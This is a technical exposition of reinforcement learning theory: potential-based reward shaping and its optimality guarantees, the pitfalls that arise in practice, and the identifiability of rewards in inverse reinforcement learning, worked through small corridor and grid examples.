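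Q*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (R(s, a, s′) + γ · the largest Q*(s′, b) over all b), summed over all s′

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, which changes nothing, and group the terms:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · the largest [Q*(s′, b) − Φ(s′)] over all b)

Let Q′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The reward inside the brackets is now R + F, and Q′ appears on both sides, so this is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. It has only one solution when γ is below 1, so Q′ must be the table of optimal values under R + F. Within each state, shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action, so the ranking of the actions does not change.

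When γ = 1, the version of the theorem in Klassen's slides assumes that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state with probability 1. The row of states violates this assumption because an agent can loop forever, but a direct calculation shows that the repair still works. Shaping adds 9 to every run from the first state to the goal, and endless looping loses 2 per round with or without shaping.

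The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the sufficiency result to work by Porteus in 1975 and say that Ng and colleagues established it again.

The second proof also shows that potential-based shaping cannot change the action gap, since both values in the difference fall by Φ(s). In every cell of the corridor, the gap under the step penalty is exactly nine times the gap under the goal reward. All of that increase comes from multiplying the goal reward by 9. Adding potential-based shaping with Φ = 10 in every cell and 0 at the goal then produces the step penalty without changing the gaps. Each move inside the corridor earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the move into the goal earns 9 − 10 = −1.

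Some potentials make the best action much easier to find. If the designer sets Φ(s) to V*(s), the optimal value of every state under the shaped reward is 0, and an agent can choose the best action from the next reward alone. With the goal reward in the corridor, every right move would earn 0, and every left move would earn the negative of that cell's action gap, from −0.0729 in cell 1 to −0.19 in cell 4. A designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, but Klassen suggests using an estimate of V* as the potential. The theorem doesn't cover how much time such an estimate saves. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that there is much less theory on when shaping makes a task easier than on when it preserves the solution.

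### Conditions that practice breaks

*A Unified Framework* states the classical guarantee for tasks with bounded rewards and γ below 1. The guarantee requires the designer to add F to the task reward and keep the potential Φ fixed during learning. It does not cover a program that replaces the task reward with one learned from people's judgements, even if the program keeps adjusting the learned reward. The potential may depend on the current step of a plan if the designer treats that step as part of the state, because Φ is then a fixed function on a larger set of states.

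If a run ends after T steps, the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) does not go to zero. It has the same effect as adding γ times the terminal state's potential to the final reward. If the goal in the corridor has a potential of −2, reaching it effectively earns 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the best policy is never to arrive. The same happens for any goal potential below about −1.11. A large positive potential would do no harm in the corridor, but in a maze with two exits it could lead the agent to the wrong one.

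Setting the potential to 0 in every terminal state fixes this, as it fixed the corridor's constant bonus. This is simple to do by hand but easy to forget when a neural network computes the potential, because the network may output any number for a terminal state. Klassen's row gives its goal a potential of 9, which is harmless because there is only one terminal state and no discounting. Subtracting 9 from all five potentials would make the goal's potential 0 without changing any shaping reward.

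Time limits cause a similar problem. If a program stops every run after 20 steps and γ is 0.99, about 82% of the last state's potential remains in the return. If Φ is minus the distance to the target, the agent gains by being close when time runs out, even if the original task doesn't reward that. To remove this effect, the program must set the potential to 0 at the cut-off, whatever state the agent is in. With a limit of 10,000 steps and the same γ, the remaining potential is too small to matter.

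**Potentials that change.** A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on, for example because it is an estimate of V* that keeps improving. The results from 1975 and 1999 covered only fixed potentials, as *Reward Shaping* notes, and an extension in 2012 allowed them to vary with time. The shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent is in s and t′ the time at which it arrives in s′. The sum still telescopes, provided that the program subtracts on departure the same number it used on arrival. Suppose it uses a potential of 3 when the agent enters a state, then lowers that potential to 0 and subtracts 0 when the agent leaves. The agent keeps the difference. If this happened regularly, a loop could become profitable again.

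This bookkeeping is difficult in many learning programs because they store past moves with their rewards and learn from them again later, so the stored shaping rewards may come from several versions of the potential. *A Unified Framework* finds that existing theory gives limited guidance on how a changing shaping reward interacts with such stored experience or with neural networks.

**Potentials on actions.** Advice often concerns actions more than states, such as "turn right at the station". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method in 2003 to potentials that depend on both:

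F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a′ is the agent's next action. The sum now telescopes to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. Shaping therefore lowers the values of actions in the same state by different amounts, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to each learned value before comparing them.

In cell 2 of the corridor, the goal reward gives moving right a value of 0.81 and moving left 0.6561. Suppose the designer recommends moving right by giving it a potential of 1 and moving left a potential of 0. The learned values become −0.19 and 0.6561, so an agent that doesn't apply the correction goes left, against the advice. Adding the potentials back to the learned values recovers the original values, and the agent goes right.

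### An attempt to make any advice safe

Potentials are an awkward way to express advice. A designer who wants to encourage two actions may give both a potential of 1, but if the agent takes one right after the other, the difference between the potentials is 0 and the encouragement disappears. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tried to let designers write any bonus they liked and have the program find a suitable potential.

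The test task was a simplified version of the bicycle problem. An agent starts in the top left corner of a 20-by-20 grid and earns a reward for reaching the bottom right corner. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. An agent collecting this bonus can alternate between moving right and moving left forever, for a return of about 50. A direct route takes 38 moves and earns about 32 in discounted bonuses, plus the discounted reward for the goal, so looping gives a higher return unless the goal reward is large.

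Instead of adding the bonus B directly, the program learns a second table Φ(s, a), using −B as its reward. For a fixed policy, this table settles where

Φ(s, a) = −B(s, a) + γ · the expected Φ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γ · E[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = B(s, a). The shaping reward is therefore a difference between potentials that equals the designer's bonus on average.

Harutyunyan and colleagues ran each version 50 times for 100 episodes. An episode is one run from the start until the goal or the time limit. The agent that received the bonus directly got worse over time as it discovered the loop. The agent with the converted bonus learned faster than an agent without advice.

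Their guarantee has a gap, however, because the agent needs to add the current value of Φ back when it chooses an action. They argue that it can skip this step because the table Φ starts at zero, but Φ changes during learning. Once Φ(s, a) has settled at minus the value of the future bonuses, the agent's learned values equal the values under the original reward plus the values of the bonuses. It would have learned the same values if it had received the bonus directly, so an agent that acts on them can fall into the same loop.

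Adding the current Φ back restores the original ranking of the actions by subtracting the value of the bonuses, so once both tables have settled, the advice has no influence on what the agent does. The good results over 100 episodes measure early learning, so they don't remove this difficulty, which concerns the values that the tables approach with more training.

The same paper's second test shows that a faulty bonus can be hard to notice. An agent must balance a pole on a moving cart for as long as possible, and it gets a bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leans. An agent that receives this bonus directly does not perform as badly as in the grid, because repeating a cycle that earns the bonus also keeps the pole up. But the bonus changes which policies are best. A policy that holds the pole perfectly upright is optimal in the original task but earns no bonus, so a policy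 that lets the pole wobble scores higher.

### What the theorem rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: if a shaping reward F is not potential-based, adding it changes the optimal policy for some transition probabilities and some reward R. They qualify this in their abstract, writing that other transformations may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

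A short construction shows why the converse holds when γ is below 1. Suppose first that F depends only on the states s and s′. For any state z, there is a potential whose shaping reward equals F on every move into z. Subtracting this shaping reward from F does not change which policies are optimal, so only the remainder matters. The remainder is 0 on every move into z, but it must be nonzero on some other move because F is not potential-based.

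Suppose the remainder of F is 4 on the move from x to y, where x, y and z are different states. The agent starts in x and can go to z either directly or through y, and it then stays in z forever. R is 2 for choosing the direct route and 0 for everything else. Under R alone, the direct route is better, with a total reward of 2 against 0. With the remainder of F added, the route through y is better, with a total of 4 against 2. If the remainder were −4, a reward of −2 for the direct route would reverse the preference in the same way.

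If some of these states coincide, the same construction works with small changes. It is simpler if F gives different amounts for two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state. R can then favour the action with the smaller F by half the difference, so that adding F makes the other action better.

This argument starts with the designer's choice of F and then constructs an environment in which F changes the optimal policy. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out other additions that preserve the optimum in a particular environment. People often think it does, and short summaries encourage that reading. Harutyunyan and colleagues, for example, call the potential-based form necessary for leaving the task unchanged, and put the qualification "Given no knowledge of the MDP dynamics" in a footnote.

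The corridor is a counterexample to the stronger reading. Adding the left-move penalty to the goal reward subtracts 1 from the reward for every left move. An agent that always moves right never incurs the penalty, so its return does not change, while the value of every left move falls by 1. "Always right" is still the only optimal policy, and the smallest gap grows from 0.0729 to 1.0729. Potential-based shaping cannot change a gap, so this penalty is not potential-based.

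Jenner and colleagues examined how much a designer must know before other additions become safe. The 1999 converse assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other. A designer whose task takes place on a grid knows more than this, because no agent can jump from one corner to another. Jenner and colleagues therefore start from a list of possible transitions. They call F optimality-preserving if adding it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for every reward and for all transition probabilities consistent with the list.

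They prove that potential-based shaping is still the only optimality-preserving addition if the environment has "distinguishing actions". Whenever two different next states are possible from a state, one action must be able to lead to the first and a different action to the second, so the agent may be able to control which one it reaches. Without this condition, the result can fail. In a game of pure chance with a single button, the agent has no choices, so every policy is optimal and adding any F keeps it optimal, whether or not F is potential-based.

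The corridor has distinguishing actions, because left and right lead to different cells, and its transitions are certain. So even a designer who knows where every move leads needs potential-based shaping to be sure of preserving the optimum for every reward. The left-move penalty preserves the optimum for the goal reward, but not for every other reward. If the original reward gave 0.5 for each bump into the wall in cell 1 and nothing else, the best policy would be to go left and keep bumping. With the penalty, each bump would give −0.5, and the best policy would be to go right.

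The framework also gives a simple check on a proposed bonus, which compares the discounted totals of F along two two-move routes with the same start and end states. Potential-based shaping gives both routes the same total. The extra 0.001 for moving up from the start of the three-by-three grid fails this check, because going up and then right to the centre earns 0.001, while going right and then up earns nothing. Passing the check on all such pairs of routes proves that a bonus is potential-based only if any two moves from the same state can lead to a common state one move later.

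In the corridor, the designer has more freedom in choosing F because they know the reward as well as the transitions. They can work out the optimal policy and add any F that keeps it optimal. Skalse and colleagues extend the 1999 result by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

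## The full set of rewards that fit an observed expert

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer watches an expert act and tries to infer the expert's reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses driving as an example. A designer writing a reward for good driving by hand would have to list every behaviour that matters and decide exactly how much more important a pedestrian is than a stop sign. A program might instead infer the reward from recordings of human drivers.

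An observer who sees an agent move right in every cell of the corridor cannot tell whether its reward function is the goal reward, the step penalty or the left-move penalty.

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) starts with the most favourable case. The observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and the expert's whole policy, and knows that this policy is optimal. The only unknown is the reward R(s), which assigns one number to each state.

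### A test for every candidate reward

Write the rewards of all the states as a column R, and let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, with one row for each state. The values of the expert's policy then form a column V that satisfies V = R + γPV. Solving for V gives

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1.

When the reward depends only on the state, all actions in a state earn the same immediate reward. The expert's action is therefore best if the next states it leads to are worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to. Let P_a be the transition matrix for taking action a in every state. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a, every entry of this column is at least zero:

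(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

To check that the expert is optimal under a reward, we only need to compare single actions using the expert's value function V. If no single change of action improves on V, then V satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, whose only solution is V*.

For the corridor, we can treat the goal as a fifth state where the agent stays forever and collects that state's reward at every step. Moving right must then lead to a state with at least as high a value as moving left, which gives four conditions: V(2) ≥ V(1), V(3) ≥ V(1), V(4) ≥ V(2) and V(goal) ≥ V(3). Any five rewards whose values meet these conditions could be the expert's.

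If every reward is zero, every policy returns zero and is optimal, so the all-zero reward fits any expert in any environment. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that a constant reward fits too. Ng and Russell call the existence of a large set of fitting rewards "degeneracy" and treat it as a key issue for all their algorithms.

Replacing "at least" with "greater than" rules out the all-zero reward. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the strict inequalities hold if and only if the expert's policy is the only optimal one. But for some experts, no state reward satisfies them. In the two-room example, only constant rewards fit an expert who stays put in both rooms, and they fit every other policy as well.

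In other cases the inequalities are informative. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example where the reward depends on two feature weights, w₀ and w₁. Once the redundant conditions are removed, two remain: w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. Neither weight can be positive, because the agent would then put off finishing to collect more reward, as it did in the corridor with too large a bonus. The penalty on the second feature must also be at least 2.539 times the penalty on the first, with no upper limit on that ratio.

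### Choosing one reward from the set

Ng and Russell proposed two preferences for choosing among the fitting rewards. The chosen reward should separate the expert's action from the next best one as clearly as possible, and it should be small, ideally zero in most states. In the version that Zhu and colleagues give, a program maximises

(the sum over states of the difference in expected next-state value between the expert's action and the next best) − λ · (the sum of the absolute rewards)

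subject to the inequalities and a limit on the size of each reward. The number λ sets how strongly the program prefers small rewards. A linear program can solve this efficiently.

In the corridor, we can solve it by hand. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the answer depends on λ as follows.

| λ | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.458 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
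| 0.458 to 1.62 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.62 to 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.8 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 5.878 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 5.878 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For λ between 2 and 5.878, the program returns the goal reward, up to scale. It would return the same answer for an expert who disliked every step, because its only information about the expert is the policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that there is always a threshold, here 5.878, above which the solution is the all-zero reward. They suggest searching for a λ just below it to get the simplest nonzero reward.

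Ng and Russell tested their method on a five-by-five grid. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, Shaz-5's later re-implementation, describes an agent that starts in the lower left corner and travels to an absorbing square in the upper right, with a 30% chance that each move goes in a random direction. The Gradient shows a true reward with one rewarded state and reports that the estimated reward became simpler as Ng and Russell increased λ. Shaz-5's program also recovered a close approximation to the true reward.

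The true reward in this grid is zero almost everywhere, and the method is biased toward such rewards. These recoveries are less impressive as a result, because they come partly from that bias and not only from the expert's behaviour.

Zhu and colleagues ran the method on a 16-by-16 grid in which moves went in a random direction 10% of the time. The cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85, where 1 means they are proportional and a random reward would score around 0. The best actions under the two rewards matched in 94% of states. Since the inequalities require the expert's action to be among the best in every state, the remaining 6% are probably ties that the program broke differently.

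### A value for each state and a penalty for each mistake

Skalse and colleagues describe the whole set of fitting rewards without choosing among them, and they allow the general form R(s, a, s′). They assume that the expert takes every optimal action with positive probability, so the observer knows exactly which actions are optimal in each state. A reward R then fits the expert if and only if there is some function Ψ (psi), which assigns a number to each state, such that

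E[R(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a

with equality exactly when a is one of the expert's actions. Here S′ is the random next state and E is the average over it. They call any change from one fitting reward to another an optimality-preserving transformation. This is a weaker requirement than the one Jenner and colleagues attach to the same adjective, because it concerns one reward in one environment.

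Suppose some Ψ meets the condition. In each state, the left side equals Ψ(s) for at least one action and never exceeds it, so Ψ(s) is the largest value of the left side over all actions. Ψ therefore satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for R, so it must be V*, and the actions with equality are the optimal ones. Conversely, if R has the right optimal actions, its V* meets the condition.

The inequality becomes easier to read if we give a name to the amount by which each action falls short. Let penalty(s, a) be Ψ(s) minus the left side. Rearranging gives

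expected reward for (s, a) = Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(S′)] − penalty(s, a)

A designer can construct a correct reward by choosing any value for each state, with 0 for terminal states, and a penalty for each action, which is zero if the action is optimal and any positive number otherwise. This is the earlier construction from a chosen table of Q* values, with each entry written as the state's value minus the action's penalty.

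The first two terms are potential-based shaping with Φ = −Ψ. Every correct reward is therefore potential-based shaping plus a generalised left-move penalty, which has a separate penalty for each wrong action. In the corridor, the left-move penalty has Ψ = 0 and all penalties equal to 1. For the goal reward, Ψ is the optimal value of each cell, and the penalties are the action gaps.

If the reward depends on the next state, the equation fixes only its average over next states, so a designer can raise the reward for one possible next state and lower it for another without changing that average. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution and prove that it is the only change to the reward that leaves every entry of Q* unchanged.

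Observers often can't assume that the expert takes every optimal action. A commuter who always takes the high street might think the park path equally good. The penalty for an action the expert never takes could then be zero, and if all the penalties are zero, the all-zero reward fits again. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) describes a result from Metelli and colleagues (2021) that covers this case. They study the "feasible reward set", which contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal, even if other policies are equally good. Their formula has the same shaping term, with a function V in place of Ψ, but the penalties can be zero or positive because ties are allowed.

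Skalse and colleagues argue that wrongly assuming the expert takes all optimal actions does little harm if the aim is to compute a good policy. This error may lead the observer to reject a good action, but not to accept a bad one.

If every penalty is zero, only the shaping terms remain, and every policy has the same expected return. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such rewards trivial and notes that the all-zero reward is only one of them. The corridor's goal reward with a bonus of exactly 1/9 per step is another. It has Ψ = 10/9 in every cell and no penalties.

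### Eight dimensions against five

A reward of the form R(s, a) for the corridor is a list of eight numbers, one for each of two actions in four cells. The decomposition also has eight numbers, which are four values of Ψ and four penalties for moving left. Each correct reward corresponds to exactly one choice of Ψ and penalties, because the rewards for moving right determine Ψ, and the rewards for moving left then determine the penalties. The only restriction is that the penalties must be positive.

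The correct rewards therefore fill an open region of the eight-dimensional space, which means that any small enough change to a correct reward gives another correct reward. This agrees with the earlier result that small errors do not change a unique best policy.

Potential-based shaping covers much less of this region. Starting from the goal reward, a designer can choose four potentials and one positive scaling factor, which gives five dimensions. Shaping leaves the four action gaps unchanged and scaling multiplies them all by the same number, so neither changes the ratios between the gaps, which account for the three missing dimensions.

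We can build a correct reward outside these five dimensions by choosing Ψ = 0, 10, 0 and 10 for cells 1 to 4, and penalties of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Cell | Reward for right | Reward for left | Q* of right | Q* of left | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | −9 | −12 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

"Always right" is the only optimal policy for this reward, even though the reward looks wrong. In cell 1 it gives the agent −9 for the correct move and only −1 for bumping into the wall, and the values rise and fall along the way instead of increasing towards the goal. Its gaps are in the proportions 1:2:3:4, and those of the goal reward are not, so no combination of shaping and rescaling turns the goal reward into this one.

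In a deterministic environment with n states outside the goal, k actions and a single best action in every state, the set of rewards that fit the expert has nk dimensions. Shaping and rescaling any one of those rewards produces a set with n + 1 dimensions. Skalse and colleagues note that in a deterministic environment a reward on state-action pairs can express every potential-based shaping, because the state and action together determine the next state.

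Each tie between optimal actions removes one dimension from the set of rewards that fit the expert. The three-by-three grid has eight cells outside the goal and four actions, so its rewards have 32 dimensions. Four of the cells have two optimal actions each, which leaves 20 wrong actions whose penalties can be chosen. These penalties and the eight values of Ψ give the set 28 dimensions. A small change to the reward in any of the four missing directions breaks a tie, as the bonus of 0.001 did.

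### What happens when the environment changes

Ng and Russell wanted the reward instead of just a copy of the policy because they saw the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient). The extra dimensions weaken the claim that it is the most transferable.

Suppose the corridor changes so that moving left in cell 1 takes the agent straight to cell 4. Under the goal reward, moving left is now worth 0.9 and moving right 0.729, so the agent moves left. Under the left-move penalty, moving left is still worth −1 and moving right 0, so the agent moves right. Both rewards fit the expert in the original corridor, but their optimal policies differ after this change.

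A goal reward with potential-based shaping still has the same optimal policies as the plain goal reward after the change. By the 1999 necessity theorem, no other addition guarantees this for every environment and reward.

The guarantee holds only if the program computes the shaping reward from the state the agent actually reaches. Suppose the cells have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal has 0, and the designer stores the shaping rewards in a fixed table of state-action pairs. In the old corridor, moving left in cell 1 kept the agent in place and earned a shaping reward of 0. With the shortcut, it should earn 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1. If the table still gives 0, moving left seems to be worth −7.2 instead of 0.9, and the agent ignores the shortcut.

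Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for rewards that depend on the next state. Their result applies to any true reward, any training and deployment environments, and any choice of a number for each state and action. Some reward then has exactly the same Q* as the true reward in training, while its expected value in deployment equals the chosen number for every state and action where the two environments' transition probabilities differ.

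In the commuter example, the bus comes with probability 1/2 during training, and the true reward is 1 if it comes and 0 if it doesn't. Another reward is −27 if it comes and 28 if it doesn't. Both average 1/2, so Q* values from the training city can't distinguish them. If the commuter moves to a city where the bus comes with probability 0.6, the true reward for waiting rises to an average of 0.6. The other reward averages 0.6 × (−27) + 0.4 × 28 = −5, so a commuter who learned that reward stops waiting for the bus.

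The general proof solves the same two equations, which require the reward to have the right average under the old probabilities and the chosen average under the new ones. Two different probability distributions over next states are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution, however small the change. A smaller change does require more extreme rewards. The result applies to any data the observer could compute from Q*, including the expert's policy. The result is a concern for robots that learn in a simulator whose physics differs slightly from the real world.

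The theorem relies on rewards that depend on s′. A reward of the form R(s, a) can't be redistributed across next states, so Q* determines it uniquely. But an observer who knows only the optimal actions has less information than one who knows Q*, and can still choose the left-move penalty and miss the shortcut.

### Evidence that narrows the set

An expert who sometimes chooses a worse action reveals more about the reward than a perfect one, provided that the expert makes large mistakes less often than small ones. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q*(s, a)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. In the corridor, the ratio of right moves to left moves in each cell is then exp(β · gap), where the gap is Q*(s, right) − Q*(s, left).

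With β = 10 and the goal reward, the expert moves right 67% of the time in cell 1 and 87% of the time in cell 4. With the left-move penalty, the expert moves left about once in 22,000 moves in any cell. An observer who knows β can calculate all four gaps from these frequencies, so only the four values of Ψ remain unknown. If β is unknown, the scale of the gaps is also unknown, and the set of rewards that fit the expert has the same five dimensions that shaping and rescaling can reach.

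Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. A Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution. The same holds for a maximum causal entropy expert, who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the second kind of expert in tasks with a fixed number of steps. Leaving out its time indices, it is

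R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(S′)]

where π(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a, and ν can be any function of the state. This matches the decomposition for optimal experts, with the logarithm of a probability in place of the freely chosen penalty.

The set of rewards that fit an expert depends on what the observer assumes about the expert's mistakes. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines separate sets of feasible rewards for optimal, maximum causal entropy and Boltzmann experts, and each set contains more than one reward.

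A reward that fits an expert in two environments must pass the tests for both. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the remaining rewards as the intersection of the sets from each environment. Seeing the expert take the shortcut in the altered corridor rules out the left-move penalty, which no amount of observation in the original corridor could do.

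Observing a noisy expert in more than one environment narrows the set further. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational expert with known β has the same reward R(s, a) in both corridors. The shortcut then removes one of the four remaining dimensions, because two rewards that fit the behaviour can now differ only by shaping that gives cells 1 and 4 the same potential. If the observer instead watched the expert in the original corridor under two discount factors, 0.9 and 0.8, the two sets of gaps would determine all eight rewards exactly. Skalse and colleagues cite Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) for earlier findings that behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity.

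Observers can also ask people which of two pieces of behaviour is better. If people's mistakes follow a Boltzmann distribution, and the observer has unlimited comparisons of pieces of any length, the data determine the reward of every possible transition. Error-free comparisons are less informative because they show which piece is better but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues find that in some environments with random transitions, error-free comparisons are not even enough to compute an optimal policy.

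Combining two sources of data narrows the set of possible rewards more than using either alone if each rules out rewards that the other does not. For example, a table of Q* values rules out shaping but not S′-redistribution, while the total returns of complete runs rule out S′-redistribution but not all shaping. Within a single environment, however, most sources seem to leave similar sets of rewards possible.

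Real observers usually see runs instead of the complete policy that the theory assumes. If an optimal expert always starts in cell 3 of the corridor, the observer never sees it in cells 1 and 2. The expert's reward might then include 1 for every bump into the wall in cell 1, for a total of 10 if an agent stays there, as long as the penalty for moving left from cell 3 is large enough to keep the expert away. The transition probabilities may also be uncertain. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) show for their own method that, with n states and k actions, on the order of n² log(nk) samples are enough to find a reward whose optimal policy is also right under the true probabilities.

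Some behaviour fits no useful reward if the observer describes the states too coarsely. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a "greedy snake" on a 48-by-48 grid, which chases a single rewarded target that reappears at a random place each time the snake collects it. The snake passes through the same cell in different directions on different chases, so a program that fits one fixed reward per cell is likely to return zero everywhere. They divide the recording each time the target moves and solve for a separate reward in each part. Alternatively, the observer could include the target's position in the state. A single fixed reward would then explain all the chases, but the number of states would rise from 2,304 to about 5.3 million.

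## What shaping saved in the grid worlds of 1999

Potential-based shaping leaves a task's optimal policies unchanged, so the benefit a designer can expect from it is faster learning. Along with their 1999 theorem, Ng, Harada and Russell reported experiments that compared learning with and without shaping. They tested two kinds of potential, one based on distance and the other on subgoals.

### Distance as a potential

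In the first task, as described in Klassen's slides, an agent starts in one corner of a square grid and must reach the opposite corner. At each step, it tries to move in one of four directions. The move works with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent goes in a random direction. Every step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so the best policy takes the fewest steps on average.

Away from the walls, the random moves cancel out on average, so an agent that always heads for the goal gets 0.8 cells closer per step. The Manhattan distance is the number of horizontal and vertical moves to the goal. If it is d, the agent needs about d/0.8 steps, which suggests the potential

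Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance from s to the goal) / 0.8

Φ₀ is an estimate of V*. Ng and colleagues compared learners shaped with Φ₀, with half of Φ₀, and without shaping.

In a ten-by-ten grid, for example, the start is 18 moves from the goal and has Φ₀ = −22.5. The walls make the average progress between 0.75 and 0.9 cells per step, so the true optimal value of the start is between −24 and −20. Φ₀ is therefore wrong by at most 2.5 there, while a learner whose values all start at zero is wrong by at least 20. Value iteration from zero needs at least 20 sweeps to correct this, because each sweep lowers a value by at most 1.

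The potential also changes what the agent can learn from a single step.

| Result of the step | Reward without shaping | With half of Φ₀ | With Φ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell closer | −1 | −0.375 | 0.25 |
| Blocked by a wall | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| One cell farther away | −1 | −1.625 | −2.25 |

Away from the walls, an attempt to move closer to the goal succeeds 90% of the time, including random moves that happen to go the right way, and takes the agent farther away 10% of the time. With Φ₀, the average reward for such an attempt is 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 2.25 = 0, while an attempt to move away averages −2. Without shaping, both attempts average −1, and the agent learns the difference between them only as values spread back from the goal.

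*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) cites the 1999 paper for experiments in which shaping sped up learning. It adds that researchers had barely analysed which shaping rewards speed up learning and which slow it down.

In the second task, the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state includes the number of flags collected, n. The subgoal potential is

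Φ₀(s) = −t · (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The formula treats the four flags and the goal as five equal stages, and the 0.5 places the agent halfway through its current stage.

If t is 50, the potential rises from −45 with no flags to −35 with one, and reaches −5 with all four. Shaping therefore adds 10 to the reward for collecting each flag and nothing to the steps in between. This potential requires no knowledge of where the flags are. Ng and colleagues also tested a more finely tuned estimate.

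### The same learner with a different starting table

Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner can get the same effect without a shaping reward. He compared a learner that receives potential-based shaping with one that receives only the original reward but starts with every entry in its Q-table higher by Φ(s). If both learners have the same experiences, their Q-values change by the same amount at every update.

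We can check this in the four-cell corridor with the goal reward, γ = 0.9 and step size α = 0.5. The potentials are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in cells 1 to 4, and 0 at the goal. The learner with shaping starts with a table of zeros. The other learner starts each entry at the potential of its cell, so both actions in cell 3 start at 0.6.

First, both learners move right from cell 3 to cell 4 and receive a task reward of 0. The shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.12. The learner with shaping compares this with its old entry of 0, so its error is 0.12. The other learner compares 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with its old entry of 0.6, so its error is also 0.12. Both learners raise their entries by half the error, or 0.06.

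Next, both learners move right from cell 4 into the goal and receive 1. The shaping reward is −0.8, so the learner with shaping updates its entry from 0 toward 0.2, while the other updates its entry from 0.8 toward 1. When they later move right from cell 3 again, the new value of cell 4 raises both learners' entries for that move.

| Move | Error in both tables | New entry with shaping | New entry without shaping | Difference |
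|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 to cell 4 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.6 |
| Cell 4 to the goal | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Cell 3 to cell 4 again | 0.15 | 0.135 | 0.735 | 0.6 |

The difference between the entries is always the potential of the state. To see why, suppose it holds before an update, so that the learner without shaping has Q(s, a) + Φ(s) wherever the other has Q(s, a). Its error is

r + γ · the largest [Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] over all b − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

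Φ(s′) is the same for every action b, so it can move outside the maximum. The error then becomes

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · the largest Q(s′, b) over all b − Q(s, a)

which is the error of the learner with shaping. Both entries therefore change equally, and the difference is still Φ(s) at the next update.

So far, the two learners have had the same experiences. They will also choose their next actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. This is true of greedy learners, which always take the action with the largest value, of ε-greedy learners, which take a random action a small fraction of the time, and of learners that use Boltzmann choice. The probabilities would differ if the learners chose actions in proportion to their Q-values. After the first update above, the values of moving right and left from cell 3 are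 0.06 and 0 in one table and 0.66 and 0.6 in the other, so the first learner would always go right and the second would do so only 52% of the time.

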